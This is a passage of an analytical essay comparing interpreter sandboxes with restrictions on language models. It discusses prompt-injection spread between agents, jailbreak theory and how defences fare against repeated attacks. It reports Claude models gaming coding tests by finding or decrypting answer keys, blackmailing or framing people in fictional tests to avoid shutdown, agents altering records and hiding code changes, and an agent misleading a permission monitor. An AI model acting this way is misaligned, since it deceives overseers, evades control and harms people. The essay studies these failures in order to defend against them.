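Green describes a danger that stronger isolation between agents might not remove. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but left one another instructions in the package service, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green compares this to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. Personal assistants could pass on harmful instructions in the same way, through email or shared documents, without any of them escaping its sandbox. OpenAI researchers have shown in tests that models will spread such instructions, but Green knew of no case outside tests.

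Blocking email would prevent this kind of spread by email, but it would also make an email assistant useless. Passing on only a few fixed fields, as Alhindi's invoice program does, would help only assistants that don't need the original text.

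## How far the comparison between interpreters and models holds

Most restrictions on language models resemble something that developers of interpreters had already tried. The table pairs each older restriction with its nearest counterpart.

| Restriction on an interpreter | Nearest restriction on a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding functions from a script (rexec, pysandbox) | A system prompt that rules out other work | Hiding takes away a name the script could call, but a prompt only adds text for the model to weigh |
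| Checking every caller's permissions (Java) | Training a model to rank its sources of instructions | Java applies its rule every time, and a model only usually does |
| Rejecting scripts outside a safe subset (RestrictedPython, ADsafe) | A classifier or topic gate | A program can check grammar exactly, but "on topic" has no grammar |
| Leaving features out of the language (Starlark, Monty) | Filtering the training data, or unlearning | A script can't add file access to Starlark, but a user can paste missing facts into a prompt |
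| Handing over references one at a time (E, WebAssembly) | Giving an agent only the functions its task needs | Close match, though misleading text can make the agent misuse a function it needs |
| Answering a confined process's requests from outside (PyPy, Chrome) | A refund function, or a policy on tool calls | Close match for actions, but no help with what a reply means |
| A virtual machine | The same virtual machine | A script contains the attack its author wrote, while an agent can look for new ones |
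| None | Training a model to refuse off-task requests | Nobody can teach an interpreter to decline |

The comparison holds best for restrictions outside the program, because a kernel or a payment system handles a request the same way whether a script or a model produced it. It is weaker between a smaller language and a model with missing knowledge. Starlark's designers know that it can't open files because they never wrote that feature, whereas a developer who uses unlearning can only test for what remains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had tried to make forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

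### Recognizing an unfamiliar request

An interpreter runs a script without regard to its purpose. If a script meant to total the month's orders opens the password file, Python treats the file like any other. Anyone who wants to prevent this has to write a rule about files, functions or addresses.

A model can follow a rule about purpose. For example, a model told to handle only a shop's orders may decline to write a wedding speech, even if no rule mentions speeches. The scoping experiments tested this ability, and some trained models refused most off-task requests of kinds they had never seen in training. pysandbox could not follow a rule about purpose, so it could block only the routes that Stinner had thought of.

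The same understanding can help a model get around a restriction. With no attacker involved, Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking so that they could decrypt its answer key. Anthropic expects more capable models to make fewer obvious mistakes but find more ways around "restrictions nobody thought to write down".

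Designers of operating systems have long assumed that a running program may be hostile. According to Li and colleagues, agents were designed on the opposite assumption, that the model cooperates. They also list problems for which no operating-system defense carries over. For example, an agent writes its own audit log, so the record of its actions comes from the program the log is meant to check.

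### Bugs and failure rates

Once Stinner had closed a hole in pysandbox, the script that had exploited it stopped working. A software fix like this lasts unless somebody reintroduces the error. A trained refusal is less reliable because models usually pick each word partly at random. A model can refuse the same message many times and then comply, and more training may make this rarer without eliminating it.

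Low rates add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a success rate of 0.1%, this gives

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Anthropic reports figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures. The second figure is lower than the 9.5% expected from 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each, although learning would be expected to raise it.

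Rounding could explain this, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts. Or some targets may be much weaker than others. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per attempt against one target in ten and no chance against the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts per target would break only 6.3% of targets, and no number of attempts could break more than 10%. OpenAI's paid attackers saw a similar gap. About four in a thousand of their attempts worked. At that rate, 52 independent attempts per task would have broken about 19% of the tasks, but the attackers broke 11.7%. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can therefore overstate the danger to a typical target, though it is little help in estimating the danger to the weakest ones.

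A hole in a sandbox does no harm until somebody finds it, but then it may work repeatedly on every unpatched copy. So a model's known failure rate isn't always worse than an unknown software bug. If one hostile message in a thousand gets a 50-dollar refund out of a shop's AI assistant, the shop can budget for the loss. But it couldn't accept that rate if a single success exposed every customer's address.

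### Why Rice's theorem didn't stop sandboxes

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose a checker could tell in advance whether any script will ever open the password file. Someone could then write a script that runs a long calculation with no access to files, then opens the password file. This script opens the file only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

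Sandboxes work without having to predict what a script will do. PyPy's controller, for example, only checks each request when it arrives, so what the script computed beforehand doesn't matter. The eBPF verifier does check programs before they run, but it can do so safely by rejecting some harmless ones.

Glukhov's argument against filters on a model's output also relies on the theorem. The shop's refund check gets around it in the same way, because the check doesn't depend on why the model chose an amount.

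This only works for rules about actions. Whether a reply does a customer's homework depends on what the reply means, so enforcing a rule against it requires judging meaning. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a model or classifier from doing that correctly nearly all the time. But sandboxes never had to judge meaning, so their success isn't evidence that it can be done reliably.

### A theorem about prompts

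A later theorem concerns language models directly. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if training makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it, some prompt can bring it back. They describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Suppose a model's distribution over text is a mixture of an ill-behaved component $\mathbb{P}_-$ and a well-behaved component $\mathbb{P}_+$. The weight $\alpha$ is the ill-behaved component's share before any prompt, and good training makes it tiny. Each sentence of a prompt is then evidence about which component is producing the text. Sentences typical of the ill-behaved component increase its share until it dominates.

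The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Every sentence has a true score for the behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).
- The ill-behaved component's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
- However much of its text has gone before, the next sentence from the ill-behaved component still favours that component by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.
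- The model's weights don't change, and the prompt can be as long as necessary.

Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The logarithm limits how much training can help. Making the ill-behaved component a million times rarer lengthens the required prompt by only $13.8/\beta$ sentences. In tests on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20, which would add only 0.7 to 2.8 sentences.

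Other defenses help to different degrees. A protective system prompt increases how much the user has to write, in proportion to the prompt's length. The model's refusals during a conversation also count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. Generating $n$ replies and keeping the best one adds only $\log n / \beta$ sentences to what the user has to write.

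Wolf and colleagues then turned a Llama 2 chat model disagreeable using about three sentences. A standard protective prompt raised that number by roughly one. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

How much the theorem proves depends mainly on $\beta$. If a model learned that a user's hostile text is a poor guide to how it should reply, such text would be weak evidence for the ill-behaved component, $\beta$ would be close to zero, and the required prompt could become impractically long. Training a model to rank its sources of instructions is partly an attempt to teach it this. Attacks still succeed, so the training has not fully worked, but newer models may fit the assumption less well than Llama 2 did.

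The evidence for the mixture is also indirect. Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues represented one of them with a copy trained to misbehave. They also assume true scores, which may not exist for a narrow task because some requests are borderline. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which studies the best result any training method could achieve, likewise relies on an ideal measure of good behaviour.

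Even with these doubts, the theorem is a good reason not to assume that a behavior has been prevented because it is rare. A general model has learned to program, so a shop that trains its assistant to refuse programming requests should expect that some prompt will still produce a sorting program. The theorem doesn't apply to the payment code, which no prompt can change.

### Why SQL injection had a fix

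Developers have solved a similar problem, which might suggest that they will solve prompt injection too. SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command, is nearly 30 years old. David C recounts that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. After a decade of breaches, developers adopted safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare.

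Websites could send the command and the visitor's text separately without losing any useful function, since a customer could still enter any name. David C argues that a model has no such separation to enforce. People also often want a model to act on what it reads, such as the steps in a supplier's email, so whether a sentence is data or an instruction may depend on what the user intended.

David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build models into their products without planning for this. The advice is to assume that an attacker could use any of the model's tools directly, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. Logging failed tool calls also helps, because attackers will probably need several tries. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

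However, the system around a model can use something close to the database fix. CaMeL settles on a program before it reads any untrusted text, much as the developer settles on the database command, and David C cites it as an early example of designing for safety. David C also suggests that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges, which the shop's refund function nearly achieves already. The argument is therefore a strong one against waiting for a cure inside the model, but a much weaker one against using models in systems that have their own limits.

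### How well good behaviour carries over

A developer can't train a model on every situation, so the value of a trained restriction depends on how well it works in new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that training can have a large effect in new situations. The paper addresses a known fault in older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed or framed people in fictional tests where doing so would serve a goal or prevent a shutdown.

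Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and training on more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

A very different training set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, did as well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did best overall on a broader audit. In other experiments, documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

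Training models on cases that resembled the tests did not improve their behaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on the tests whether or not its training carries over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test also makes the remaining problems harder to detect.

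Later work at Anthropic is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After making progress on blackmail, Anthropic looked for other failures in simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

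Results also vary between models. An OpenAI experiment had found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour broadly. When Samyani and Jozdien repeated it in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), they got the same result with one open model but much weaker results with others, perhaps because their training data was not good enough for newer models. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues showed that two models can learn different values from identical examples, depending on which documents about their intended values they were trained on first.

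These findings are compatible. Training can carry over to new situations, and explaining the reasons for a behaviour seems to help, but nobody can yet reliably predict how far it will carry over in a particular case. It is also unclear how much of this applies to narrow tasks. Human writing is full of reasons not to blackmail people, but a model has less to generalize from when a rule is one company's choice, such as letting an assistant discuss orders but not recipes.

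### The cases for training, architecture and both

The case for training is strongest where software has no forbidden action to block. Kutasov and colleagues argue that developers can't list every situation in advance, so a model has to learn why some actions are better than others. Only this kind of judgement can help when an agent uses a permitted payment function to pay a false invoice. Training can also improve quickly once researchers can measure a fault. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found training fixes for all ten kinds of failure it was given, without reducing the models' abilities. The fixes were scored on public benchmarks, though, so it isn't clear how well they would work elsewhere.

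Success with today's models may not last either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), originally written for Anthropic's staff, evhub considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

Li and colleagues argue for architectural limits because they think only a monitor outside the model can meet Anderson's requirements. The main advantage of such a limit is that it doesn't depend on why something went wrong. Anthropic points out that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. The weakness is that somebody has to know what the job requires and build the boundary correctly. The escapes of 2026 showed how hard it can be to build one correctly.

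Anthropic recommends containment first, with training added on top. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes that year's incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also mentions a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so blocking the network would have defeated the purpose of the test. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a similar view of much more powerful systems and wants developers to control both what AIs are motivated to do and which options they have.

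Combining is the most convincing of the three positions, but its benefit is easy to overestimate. If a model attempts something harmful once in a thousand tasks and the boundary fails once in a thousand attempts, harm follows once in a million tasks only if the two failures are independent. They often aren't, because a model trying to get out will look for the boundary's weak points. The two layers can also share a weakness. Li and colleagues found a permission monitor, itself a language model, that received text the agent controlled, so the agent could mislead it. The shop's refund limit avoids this because the code that compares the amount with 50 dollars never reads the conversation.
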